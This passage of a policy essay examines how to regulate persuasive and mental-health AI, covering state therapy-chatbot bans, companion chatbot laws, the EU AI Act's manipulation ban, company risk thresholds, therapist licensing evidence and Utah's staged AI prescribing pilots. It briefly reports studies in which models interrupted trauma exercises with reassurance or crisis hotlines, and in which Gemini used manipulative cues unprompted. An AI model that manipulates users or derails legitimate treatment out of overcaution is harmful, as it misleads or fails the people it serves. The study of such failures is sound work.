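These comparisons help designers who want to behave well, but they are a poor basis for deciding whom to regulate. All four categories depend on what the maker guarantees, so a company can reduce its duties by guaranteeing less. General assistants guarantee nothing about mental health, yet more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to a figure that Cooper and colleagues cite. The experts saw part of this problem, since none of them considered a chatbot responsible if its maker couldn't explain how it was supposed to help. The researchers' example of such a chatbot was ordinary ChatGPT when people use it to relax.

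### What the system does in conversation

Illinois tried to close this gap by regulating the activity. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

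The Act also limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and record keeping, and to process recordings or transcripts of sessions if the client consents in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or have any "therapeutic communication" with a client. That term includes offering reassurance to someone in distress, if this happens in a clinical or professional setting.

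Nevada's statute is more lenient with companies and stricter with therapists. It bars companies from making misleading claims and from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This wording probably doesn't cover a general assistant that ends up counselling a user, because nobody programmed it specifically for that. Therapists may use AI only for administrative support, such as managing notes, and must check the accuracy of those notes themselves. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

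Even the Illinois Act leaves it unclear whether general assistants are covered. Its definition of therapy does not mention marketing, so read literally, it could apply to any chatbot that tries to improve a user's mental health. Newsday took a narrower view in a report on the early state laws, saying that many of them do not cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies do not explicitly market as therapy. Some app makers blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for legal clarity. If the narrower view prevails, coverage will in practice depend on the maker's claims again, even under a law that appears to regulate what a system does.

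### Why the lists of states differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A month earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) listed six states with laws on the subject, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. In April, the map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) showed five, including Idaho.

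Some of the differences come from timing. Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont enacted their laws in June, after MultiState drew its map, and Rhode Island's does not take effect until January 2027. Method also contributes, because Moen, who writes for the maker of a wellness app, included only laws whose official text he could read.

The larger problem is that "ban" covers several different rules. Utah is on two of the lists, but it allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*. Tennessee is on all three, but its law, as Becker's describes it, restricts only what a system claims to be, so a company could comply by rewriting its website. Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently, so a company there would have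 to bring in a professional.

California nearly joined the list. Senate Bill 903 would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to an April analysis by the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development (2026). Licensed professionals could still have used AI for limited administrative and supplementary tasks. The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed AB 1979, which also affects therapists. California still has its ban on impersonating health professionals and its law on companion chatbots, but not the broader rule that only licensed people may provide psychotherapy.

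### Whether the bans block supervised use

The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* argues that Illinois and Nevada have excluded the people best able to make AI safer. Under the Illinois Act, a psychologist may not assign a patient a chatbot for journaling, practising social situations or structured anxiety exercises, even with close monitoring. Patients can still use a general-purpose assistant at home unsupervised. The institute adds that the law bars psychologists from guiding a client through a chatbot session but allows unlicensed life coaches to do so.

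The point about life coaches looks wrong. The Act's exceptions don't mention them, and its general ban applies to anyone without a licence who offers a service to improve mental health, so a coach who offered one would probably break the law too. The rest of the objection is sound, because the ban on therapeutic communication has no exception for supervised use.

Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, show how unclear the Act's scope is. Patients are more likely to do their therapy homework if they get a text asking about it and praise when they reply. If AI sends the praise, it may be engaging in therapeutic communication. Software that listens to a session and alerts the therapist to a possible suicide risk may be detecting a mental state, which the Act forbids even with the patient's consent. The Act also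 has no exemption for research, so it may prevent the trials that could show whether a tool is safe. Szoke and colleagues would let consenting patients use tools that had passed such trials.

Supporters of the bans reply that a therapist's responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Senator Padilla, who wrote the Californian bill, argued in a press release from his office that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Maldonado, a Virginia legislator whose bill copied the Illinois law, pointed to recent suicides by teenagers who had talked to chatbots. But those were not therapy chatbots, as *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* notes, so a ban on AI therapy might not have applied to them.

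Tests of how chatbots perform in therapy provide better support. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. All four were nearly perfect at acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients down when the treatment required patients to stay with the memory, or suggested crisis hotlines during a controlled exercise. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the failures are specific and a clinician would recognise them.

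This is a good reason to stop a company from selling such a model as a replacement for a therapist, but a much weaker reason to stop a therapist from using one for a narrow task that she has chosen and can check. The same paper cites a trial with 210 participants in which a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that bans could deny residents this kind of treatment. Besides protecting patients, the Illinois ban is meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers, according to the announcement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

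Vermont's compromise keeps unsupervised AI therapy off the market without forbidding therapists to supervise it. According to DHInsights, the state's law allows professionals to use AI tools that meet federal health privacy rules if they first review and approve the services, and it exempts studies that an ethics board has approved. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would create a narrower exemption in that state, for research at academic medical centres with ethics approval, prior safety tests and live monitoring for crises. The AI could only supplement the work of licensed professionals, and the exemption would expire in 2030.

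### Companion chatbots and the drafting of exemptions

Companion chatbot laws also cover systems based on what they do, but a system can be covered without offering anything like treatment. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found such laws in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states due to follow in 2027. All of them apply to AI that holds continuing conversations with users, and most apply only if the system also has human-like features. They require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect minors and respond when a user is in crisis. A few also require reporting.

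California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by capability. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with a good memory could fit that description even if its maker did not intend it as a companion. The law exempts several kinds of product, including customer service bots and certain video game characters.

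Companies concentrate their lobbying on exemptions like these. According to McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), they have tried to write state chatbot rules that leave out some of their main products. A company can persuade a legislature to define the regulated function so that its own product falls just outside the definition, even though it can't easily hide what the product does. Georgia resisted at least one such exclusion, and its law covers chatbots embedded in other platforms without exemption, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

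In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft national measures that take a function-based approach, covering AI services that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users. The draft would prohibit emotional manipulation and bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives or making users dependent. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. Services with more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would need a security assessment. The draft is unusual because it treats dependence itself as a harm, while most American laws address it indirectly through disclosures and reminders. It would not cover a persuasive system that makes no attempt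 at emotional contact, such as a dry, well-informed sales assistant.

### Effects and the "significant harm" condition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines a test of method with a test of effect. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the main ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show four things:

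- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

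A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm.

Article 5 can apply to a system that distorts people's behaviour even if the company never meant it to. The harm condition is a larger obstacle to applying it. If a chatbot invents a deadline to sell a savings account and the customer loses a few euros in interest, Article 5 probably does not apply, but it probably does if the chatbot persuades her to put her life savings into a fraud. A million small losses are harder to classify. So is a changed vote, because it is unclear who is harmed, and how, when someone votes for a different candidate.

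*The therapeutic caveat* quotes draft wording that exempted AI systems used for "approved therapeutic purposes" if the patient had given specific informed consent, and warns that companies might stretch this exemption to cover products with little therapeutic value. The enacted law moved the idea into a recital, part of the explanatory preamble. The recital says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, carried out to medical standards and with consent. A wellness app with a loose claim to be therapeutic would probably not fit that description.

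The EU also addresses manipulation at the level of the model. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Signatories must therefore look for a risk, whereas Article 5 requires proof that a particular system harmed someone or was likely to.

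### Company thresholds

Google's policy comes closest to a trigger based purely on capability. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

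Google tests a new frontier model's capacity for manipulation before first releasing it. An alert threshold below the critical level is supposed to warn staff, who then assess how close the model is to that level and plan a response. If the model reaches the critical level, staff have to build and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether to release the model. Google recommends only moderately strict security for the model's files because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and society to have some defences. It labels the critical level exploratory.

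Under this wording, a model has to change both beliefs and behaviour to reach the level, so one that gets people to act without changing their minds, as in the petition experiments, might not qualify. Google chooses the high-stakes contexts, runs the tests and judges the results. It may take into account that other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models to justify its own release.

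OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on rules about use. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as a category with its own risk levels. In April 2025 the company removed the category and said it would handle the problem through its usage policies and other measures, including a ban on using its models for political campaigning. Anthropic has built its scaling policy around weapons and automated AI research, and deals with manipulation mainly through a usage policy that restricts deceptive election content and voter targeting. But both companies signed the EU code, so they have agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe even though it is not a threshold in their own frameworks.

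A usage policy is a rule about function that a company enforces against its customers when it notices a violation. It doesn't apply to someone who runs another developer's open-weight model. A capability test before release would also underestimate what a determined user could do with an open-weight model, because further training can make the model more persuasive, as AISI's work with Llama showed.

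A legislature could set its own threshold for persuasiveness, but it would have to choose the topic, the audience and the standard of comparison. If it regulated any AI more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, the rule might cover nearly every popular assistant, because ordinary commercial chatbots already passed that test in Chen and colleagues' experiment on tuition fees. A threshold high enough to exempt those assistants might also exempt a canvassing bot that a campaign built on one of them.

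### Four systems under the four triggers

Suppose four companies build products on the same general-purpose model. One sells a therapy bot that offers exercises for depression. Another runs a companion chatbot, and a third supplies a campaign with a bot that canvasses voters by text message. The fourth offers a general assistant that people consult on topics ranging from recipes to divorce. The table shows how the kinds of rule described above would apply to each product.

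| System | Name | Claimed purpose | Conversation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy bot | Covered if it calls itself a therapist | Covered if the maker claims to treat depression | Covered in states such as Illinois and Nevada | Only through tests of the underlying model |
| Companion chatbot | Covered if a character claims to be a clinician | Not covered | Covered by companion chatbot laws | Only through tests of the underlying model |
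| Canvassing bot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by therapy or companion laws | Possibly, if a test includes political persuasion |
| General assistant | Covered only if it claims to be a clinician | Usually not covered | Uncertain, and depends on the exemptions | Covered if the developer tests for manipulation |

The therapy bot is the easiest system to cover, but its maker has the most ways to avoid the rules. The maker can escape the title rule, and probably the device rules, by renaming the bot a "mood coach" and replacing "depression" with "low spirits". This would be harder in Illinois, where a service to improve mental health counts as therapy whatever the maker calls it, although the company could argue that it sells self-help material.

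Whether the rules cover a companion chatbot depends almost entirely on what it does. Its maker promises company rather than treatment, so medical device law doesn't apply, and rules on professional titles apply only when a character poses as a professional. Companion chatbot laws do cover it, but they mostly require disclosure and crisis response. A company can meet those requirements and still design the chatbot to discourage people from saying goodbye.

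The general assistant is the hardest system to classify because it performs all the other functions at one time or another. It might help a user write a shopping list and, a few days later, talk him through a panic attack. A rule that covered the whole product would also regulate help with shopping lists. If the rule covered only certain conversations, the company would have to recognise them as they happened, which means monitoring what users say about their mental health.

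These rules cover the canvassing bot least, although experiments have measured political persuasion more thoroughly than any other kind. The bot does not present itself as a professional, treat an illness or depend on a continuing relationship. In Europe, Article 5 would apply only if the bot used manipulative or deceptive techniques and a regulator could show significant harm, and a bot that made an accurate, one-sided case would meet neither condition. The developer's usage policy may forbid the work if the campaign rents a commercial model, but the campaign can avoid that restriction by downloading an open-weight model and training it further.

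## Licensing the people and firms who practise

Several state laws on AI therapy allow licensed professionals to do things that AI may not do alone. These laws rest on the assumption that licences protect patients, as would a plan to license persuasive AI. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Therapists' credentials predict patients' results poorly, but licensing also gives the state a way to stop dangerous people from practising. Researchers have barely measured how well that works.

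### From the degree to the disciplinary hearing

Each American state runs its own licensing, so requirements vary. A psychologist generally needs a doctorate, while counsellors, clinical social workers and family therapists need a master's degree. The degree requirement keeps out people who have never studied mental illness and might mistake mania for good spirits. Graduates then treat clients under a licensed supervisor, often for around 3,000 hours. The supervisor discusses cases with them and shares responsibility for the work. Supervision should catch failings that essays don't reveal, such as changing the subject whenever a client mentions suicide.

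Applicants then take a standardised examination, often with a separate paper on state law. A board can't inspect every university course, so the examination guards against courses that pass everyone. The board also checks for criminal convictions and for disciplinary action in other states. The licence covers a defined scope of practice, so a counsellor, for instance, may not prescribe drugs. Professional rules narrow this further by requiring therapists to stay within what they have trained to do, so that a competent couples counsellor doesn't take on a patient with severe anorexia.

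After that the board mostly waits for complaints. When one arrives, staff decide whether the alleged conduct would break a rule if it happened. An investigator may then request the therapist's notes, interview both sides and consult an expert. If the evidence is strong enough, the board files charges, which the therapist can settle or contest at a hearing. The hearing protects therapists from false accusations, and American law requires something like it because it treats a professional licence as property. Sanctions range from a reprimand to compulsory supervision, suspension and revocation. Boards report them to a national data bank, which makes it harder for a therapist who loses a licence in one state to start again in another.

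Complaints are the weak point of licensing, because therapy happens in private and a client may not know that what the therapist did was wrong. Earlier research cited in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) suggests that patients rarely tell therapists or services about bad reactions.

It is also hard to find out how boards treat the complaints they receive. The national data bank records sanctions but not dismissed complaints, so it can't show what share of complaints led to a sanction. A low number of sanctions could mean that therapists behave well, that clients don't complain or that the board is reluctant to act. Work by the legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth gives some reason to suspect reluctance. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), she found that state law requires most American licensing boards to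 have a majority of members from the profession they regulate. In a later book, *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she describes boards that pursued unlicensed competitors keenly but gave their own licensees repeated second chances. She observed particular boards, mainly in Tennessee, so her account does not show how common this is nationally.

### Credentials and patients' results

In 1979 Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with paraprofessionals, meaning helpers with some training but no professional qualification. He concluded that the paraprofessionals' clients did at least as well, and sometimes better. In 1984 Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers concluded that paraprofessionals' patients improved more. Berman and Norton objected in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (1985) that this conclusion relied on unsuitable studies and faulty statistics.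 They left out the problem studies, reanalysed the data and found that the two groups were generally equally effective. Professionals may have done slightly better in brief treatments and with older patients.

Experience doesn't predict therapists' results well either. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists over several years for *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016) and found that the therapists' results got very slightly worse on average.

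The most detailed recent evidence comes from treatment of traumatised children. Grainger, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between therapist factors and treatment efficacy in randomized controlled trials*, pooled 40 trials of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a child works through memories of the traumatic event. The therapy reduced symptoms by 0.70 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, a fairly large effect. Trials that used clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had the largest effect, 1.11, and the difference between them and other professionals was only just statistically significant. That difference disappeared when the researchers kept only trials whose comparison group also received some treatment. The therapy also worked in the seven trials that used lay therapists with no health care qualification.

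This is weaker evidence of equality than it first appears. Children were not randomly assigned to a psychologist or a lay therapist, so the comparison is between whole trials, which differed in many other ways. Some of the groups also contained very few trials. The lay therapists had a lot of help, too. Therapists were trained in the specific treatment in 33 of the 40 trials and had clinical supervision in 33, often at least every two weeks. Therapists in ordinary practice can have much less training and supervision. In a Canadian survey that Grainger and colleagues cite, 78% of the therapists who treated traumatised children had never trained in a trauma approach, and 66% had never worked under a clinical supervisor.

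The trials show that lay people can deliver a well-defined treatment if they receive training in it and continued supervision. American boards usually require supervision only until they grant the licence. A rule based on this evidence would put less weight on the degree and more on continued supervision. That would be hard to fit into the present system, but it would make licensing easier to adapt to machines.

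Therapists vary in effectiveness, and patients can't judge a therapist's effectiveness from a diploma. Grainger and colleagues cite research in which patients of the most effective therapists recovered at twice the rate of patients of the least effective.

### Why an average can miss a dangerous therapist

These studies compare average results, which a few dangerous practitioners barely affect, so none of them shows that licensing fails to remove such people. Suppose that one therapist in 200 is dangerous, and that this therapist's patients finish treatment one standard deviation worse off than other patients. Removing all such therapists would improve the average result by 0.005 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 600,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, and Grainger and colleagues accepted trials with as few as ten.

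Trials are also unlikely to include therapists who borrow money from clients or sleep with them, because researchers choose and supervise the staff. Even if such a therapist took part, researchers measure symptoms, and the misconduct may leave symptom scores unchanged for a while. For the same reasons, trials can't show that licensing succeeds in removing these therapists. Its success depends on how often therapists do harm and whether licensing boards hear about it.

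### How often therapy does harm

Trials have recorded harm poorly, so the best figures come from surveys of patients. In the largest, 763 of 14,587 people treated in England and Wales, or 5.2%, reported lasting negative effects, according to *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021). McQuaid and colleagues found a higher rate, about 14%, among 662 patients of specialist English services, which treat more severe and complicated cases. Only 14.8% of the people sent their questionnaire returned it. Older people were more likely to reply and less likely to report harm, so the true rate may be higher. But patients with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the estimate too high.

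Strauss and colleagues screened 5,562 German adults from the general population, rather than from clinic lists. They found 414 who had been in therapy during the previous six years and interviewed 244 by telephone. More than half (56.6%) reported at least one negative effect that they attributed to the treatment, most often the return of unpleasant memories. About 13% said their physical well-being had deteriorated, and the same share said their ability to work had. Two-thirds reported that their depressed mood had improved.

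The German interviewers also asked about misconduct. About 17% of patients had felt violated by something the therapist said, and 16 people felt forced by the therapist to do things they did not want to do, such as facing a feared situation. One person reported sexual assault, one physical assault and one a breach of confidentiality. Single cases among 244 people are too few to estimate a rate, though even a low rate would matter in a profession with millions of clients.

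A licensing board could act on very little of this. A painful memory, for example, may return because trauma treatment is working as it should. Some harm also comes from the service rather than the therapist. In the English survey, patients who thought they had received the wrong number of sessions had about three times the odds of reporting a bad or neutral after-effect, and the service often limits that number. The survey can't prove that these limits caused the harm, since unhappy patients may find fault with everything. Still, licensing individuals is a poor way to regulate a badly run organisation, and most persuasive AI will come from organisations.

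### Britain without a licence

In Britain anyone may call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor and start seeing clients. The law regulates some related professions, including art therapists and practitioner psychologists, but psychotherapists join registers voluntarily. The Professional Standards Authority, an oversight body accountable to Parliament, accredits those registers, which set training standards and must operate a complaints process. The Professional Standards Authority (2026) counts 14 registers in mental health, with more than 80,000 practitioners between them. Employers can require membership, as the National Health Service in England has done for some new psychological roles.

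A register can expel a member but can't stop that person from working. UKCP's *Statutory regulation of psychotherapy* (2026), a briefing from a professional body with over 10,000 members, warns that unsafe therapists can move between registers or resign to avoid scrutiny. As evidence, it links to the case of a 77-year-old Brighton therapist jailed for 11 years for sexually assaulting a client. UKCP would support regulation by law under certain conditions, such as a single public register and real powers to remove people. It also wants the law to preserve the current variety of therapies and training routes.

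Karin Smyth, a health minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had no current plans to regulate the two professions by law or to set minimum training standards. In *Mental Health Services*, Smyth (2026) argued that oversight must be proportionate to the risk and that practice requirements are a matter for employers. Relying on employers does not protect the clients of a self-employed therapist who rents a room and advertises online.

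The government has better reasons than that one for its caution. An earlier government planned compulsory regulation in 2007, but many therapists objected that a state regulator would impose one medical model on a varied field, and in 2011 the next government chose accredited registers instead. If credentials predict results as weakly as the trials suggest, a compulsory qualification might exclude good therapists without improving treatment. Giving the registers the power to bar people for misconduct would be more useful, and a government could do this with minimal degree requirements.

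The English and German surveys can't settle the dispute because they asked different patients different questions. Six of the registers have set up an independent Commission on the Future of Counselling and Psychotherapy to consider, among other things, whether the rules should change. In July 2026 the Professional Standards Authority expected the commission's findings later that year.

Britain does license one way of influencing minds, stage hypnotism. Under the Hypnotism Act 1952, a hypnotist generally needs the local authority's permission to perform in public. The authority can attach conditions, and the performer may not hypnotise anyone under 18. The Act defines hypnotism by its effect, as a process that produces a trance in which the mind is more susceptible to suggestion or direction. But it exempts the treatment of disease, so a hypnotherapist needs no permission even to treat the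 same person every week.

The Act licenses events, which avoids the argument about credentials. A show has a date, a place and a named performer, and an official can attend. A regulator could copy this for persuasive AI by requiring permission for each campaign, with a stated audience, goal and end date, without regulating the underlying model. This would work best for large, planned efforts. A chatbot that talks to each person alone would be harder to regulate this way, because there is no public event for an official to attend.

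### What licensing costs

Economists mostly worry that licensing reduces the supply of workers and lets those who remain charge more. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared occupations on either side of American state borders and estimated that licensing shrinks an occupation's workforce by roughly a fifth. A 2015 White House review of the research found that stricter licensing usually went with higher prices and only occasionally with better quality. In one study of an online marketplace for home repairs, customers in states with stricter rules paid more and were no more satisfied.

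Midwifery is an important exception. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that fewer mothers died after American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Unlike a homeowner, who can see whether a tap still drips and say so in a review, a woman in labour could not tell beforehand whether her midwife washed her hands. Licensing seems more likely to be worthwhile where mistakes are grave and customers can't judge the work. Psychotherapy fits that description fairly well, and so does covert persuasion, since its targets may not know they are being persuaded.

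In mental health, licensing can also leave people without treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural care. Where care is this scarce, a requirement that keeps out competent lay therapists could do more harm than a few bad therapists would.

Strict licensing need not cause a shortage of AI services as it can with therapists. A therapist can see only a few dozen clients a week, so the number of licences limits the number of appointments, whereas a single licensed chatbot could talk to millions of people. But strict licensing could leave users with only two or three companies to choose from, because a large company can spread the cost of a licence application over far more users than a small one can.

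### Who would hold the licence for an AI system

A human therapist decides what to say and says it. With persuasive AI, several parties share that work. The developer trains the model and shapes its default behaviour. The deploying firm writes the model's instructions, decides who can use it and usually holds the transcripts. If a political campaign hires that firm, the campaign's staff choose the audience and the goal.

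The experiments described earlier suggest that licensing only the developer or only the deploying firm would leave a gap. Gemini used manipulative cues far more often when researchers told it to, so whoever writes the instructions has a large influence. But it used some even when researchers gave it only a goal, so a campaign could unintentionally manipulate voters because of tendencies that came from the developer. Pharmacy is a workable precedent, since regulators commonly license both the premises and the pharmacist. For persuasive AI, the deploying firm could hold a licence and name a person who answers for the system's conduct, while the developer supplied test results for the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can't see how it is used after download, so nearly all the responsibility would have to fall on the deploying firm.

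Clinicians seem to favour putting most of the responsibility on organisations. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions on its own. When something went wrong, respondents assigned more responsibility to AI companies, health systems and regulators than to individual physicians. They accepted more of it themselves if the AI had flagged the case and a clinician had reviewed it. The sample was small and drawn from email lists, and the respondents' own liability was in question, but the principle is sensible, because people can't fairly be held responsible for decisions they were never shown.

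The entry requirements are harder to adapt. Most current models would pass a written examination, and passing is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a session. In tests by Suhas BN and colleagues, models acknowledged a trauma patient's feelings almost perfectly and then interrupted the treatment. A defined scope of practice suits a product that does one kind of work, such as an acne app, but hardly suits a general assistant. Supervised practice is the easiest requirement to adapt, and one American state has already tried it.

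### Utah's supervised practice

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a particular state rule for one company, one product and one set of tasks, normally for up to 12 months, but the regulator of the profession concerned must agree. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. The acne app, made by Nolla Health, examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and can write a first prescription for a cream or gel.

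Doctors' supervision of the AI in Utah's acne prescription pilot loosens in stages. Doctors take part in the first 100 prescriptions, review the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then check a sample, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that rules out the prescription, such as pregnancy. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

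The state says it has not licensed anyone new. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, and patients can still sue. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, as Sunil reports. His description becomes more accurate at each stage. In that pilot, a physician will remain the named prescriber even once the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026), though Doctronic has also accepted liability.

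The Doctronic pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, also showed how easily a new regulatory scheme can bypass existing regulators. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that other medical experts had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory.

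The board's objection had some effect anyway. The board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the AI office. The state also tightened Doctronic's terms to require 250 supervised renewals for each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total.

Numbers like these can show that an AI rarely disagrees with doctors, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be about a 60% chance that the first 500 included no such case. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it is a bigger concern in a pilot by Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Physicians in the pilot must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, and the system must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.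 If a harm occurred in one case in 1,000, there would still be nearly a 30% chance that it appeared in none of those 1,250 cases.

A system can also agree with doctors without improving outcomes for patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, about three months into the Doctronic pilot the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit either, and an outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

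Many clinicians would not go even this far. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, at most 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk drugs, which is what the Nolla pilot is working towards. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complicated conditions. Prescribers have an obvious interest in the answer, but they also know that cases that seem routine can hide problems.

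### From acne to argument

Staged supervision needs a standard for judging the machine. Dermatologists usually agree about mild acne and can consult a published guideline when they don't, but therapists may disagree about whether to comfort a patient or press on. Nobody can say what a supervising professional should approve when a bot argues for a tax cut. A reviewer could check the facts and look for invented deadlines or appeals to guilt, but would have no basis for calculating an agreement rate on the argument itself.

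Utah has begun trying staged supervision on a conversational app. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes a mental health app that uses guided conversations and is being introduced in phases in school districts. The app is closer to psychotherapy than any of the prescribing pilots, and it is harder to supervise because a reviewer has to read a whole exchange to find the harmful sentence.

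Licensing a chatbot has one large advantage over licensing a therapist, because the firm that runs the chatbot can keep every word. When a client accuses a therapist, an investigator often has only two conflicting memories and some brief notes. A regulator could sample chatbot transcripts without waiting for a complaint, which would help fix the weakest part of the present system. Users would lose some privacy, though, and might speak less freely to a companion or therapy bot if they knew an inspector could read the conversation.

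Supervision would also have to continue as the product is updated, because a company can replace its model far faster than a psychologist is likely to change after passing a licensing examination. The two releases of GPT-4o that AISI compared differed so much in persuasiveness that a regulator could have inferred little about the newer one from a licence based on the older. The simplest remedy is to send each substantial update back to full review, as Utah does after a severe adverse event, although this would be expensive for companies that update often.

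### What striking off would mean

When a board revokes a therapist's licence, a few dozen clients have to find someone else, but if a regulator revoked permission for a widely used model, every user would lose it at once, including those who were safe with it and those who depended on it for company. A regulator would probably hesitate to do this, much as officials hesitate to close a bank. Smaller sanctions would be more credible, such as barring a firm from one kind of conversation or requiring human review until it fixed a fault.

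Revoking a model's licence would also be easy to evade. The developer could train the model a little further, rename it and apply again, as a British therapist can leave one register and join another. Sanctioning the firm and the responsible person makes more sense, because their identities don't change with the software.

Utah may end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in it, whereas a licensed therapist has a property right in the licence. That discretion is useful when the product is an acne app. But a governor facing re-election could use the same discretion over canvassing bots to silence the other party, so a licence for political bots would need the hearings and appeals that make licensing boards slow. Even with those protections, American courts might reject it as a restriction on speech, an objection Colorado faced when it regulated what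 counsellors may say to clients.

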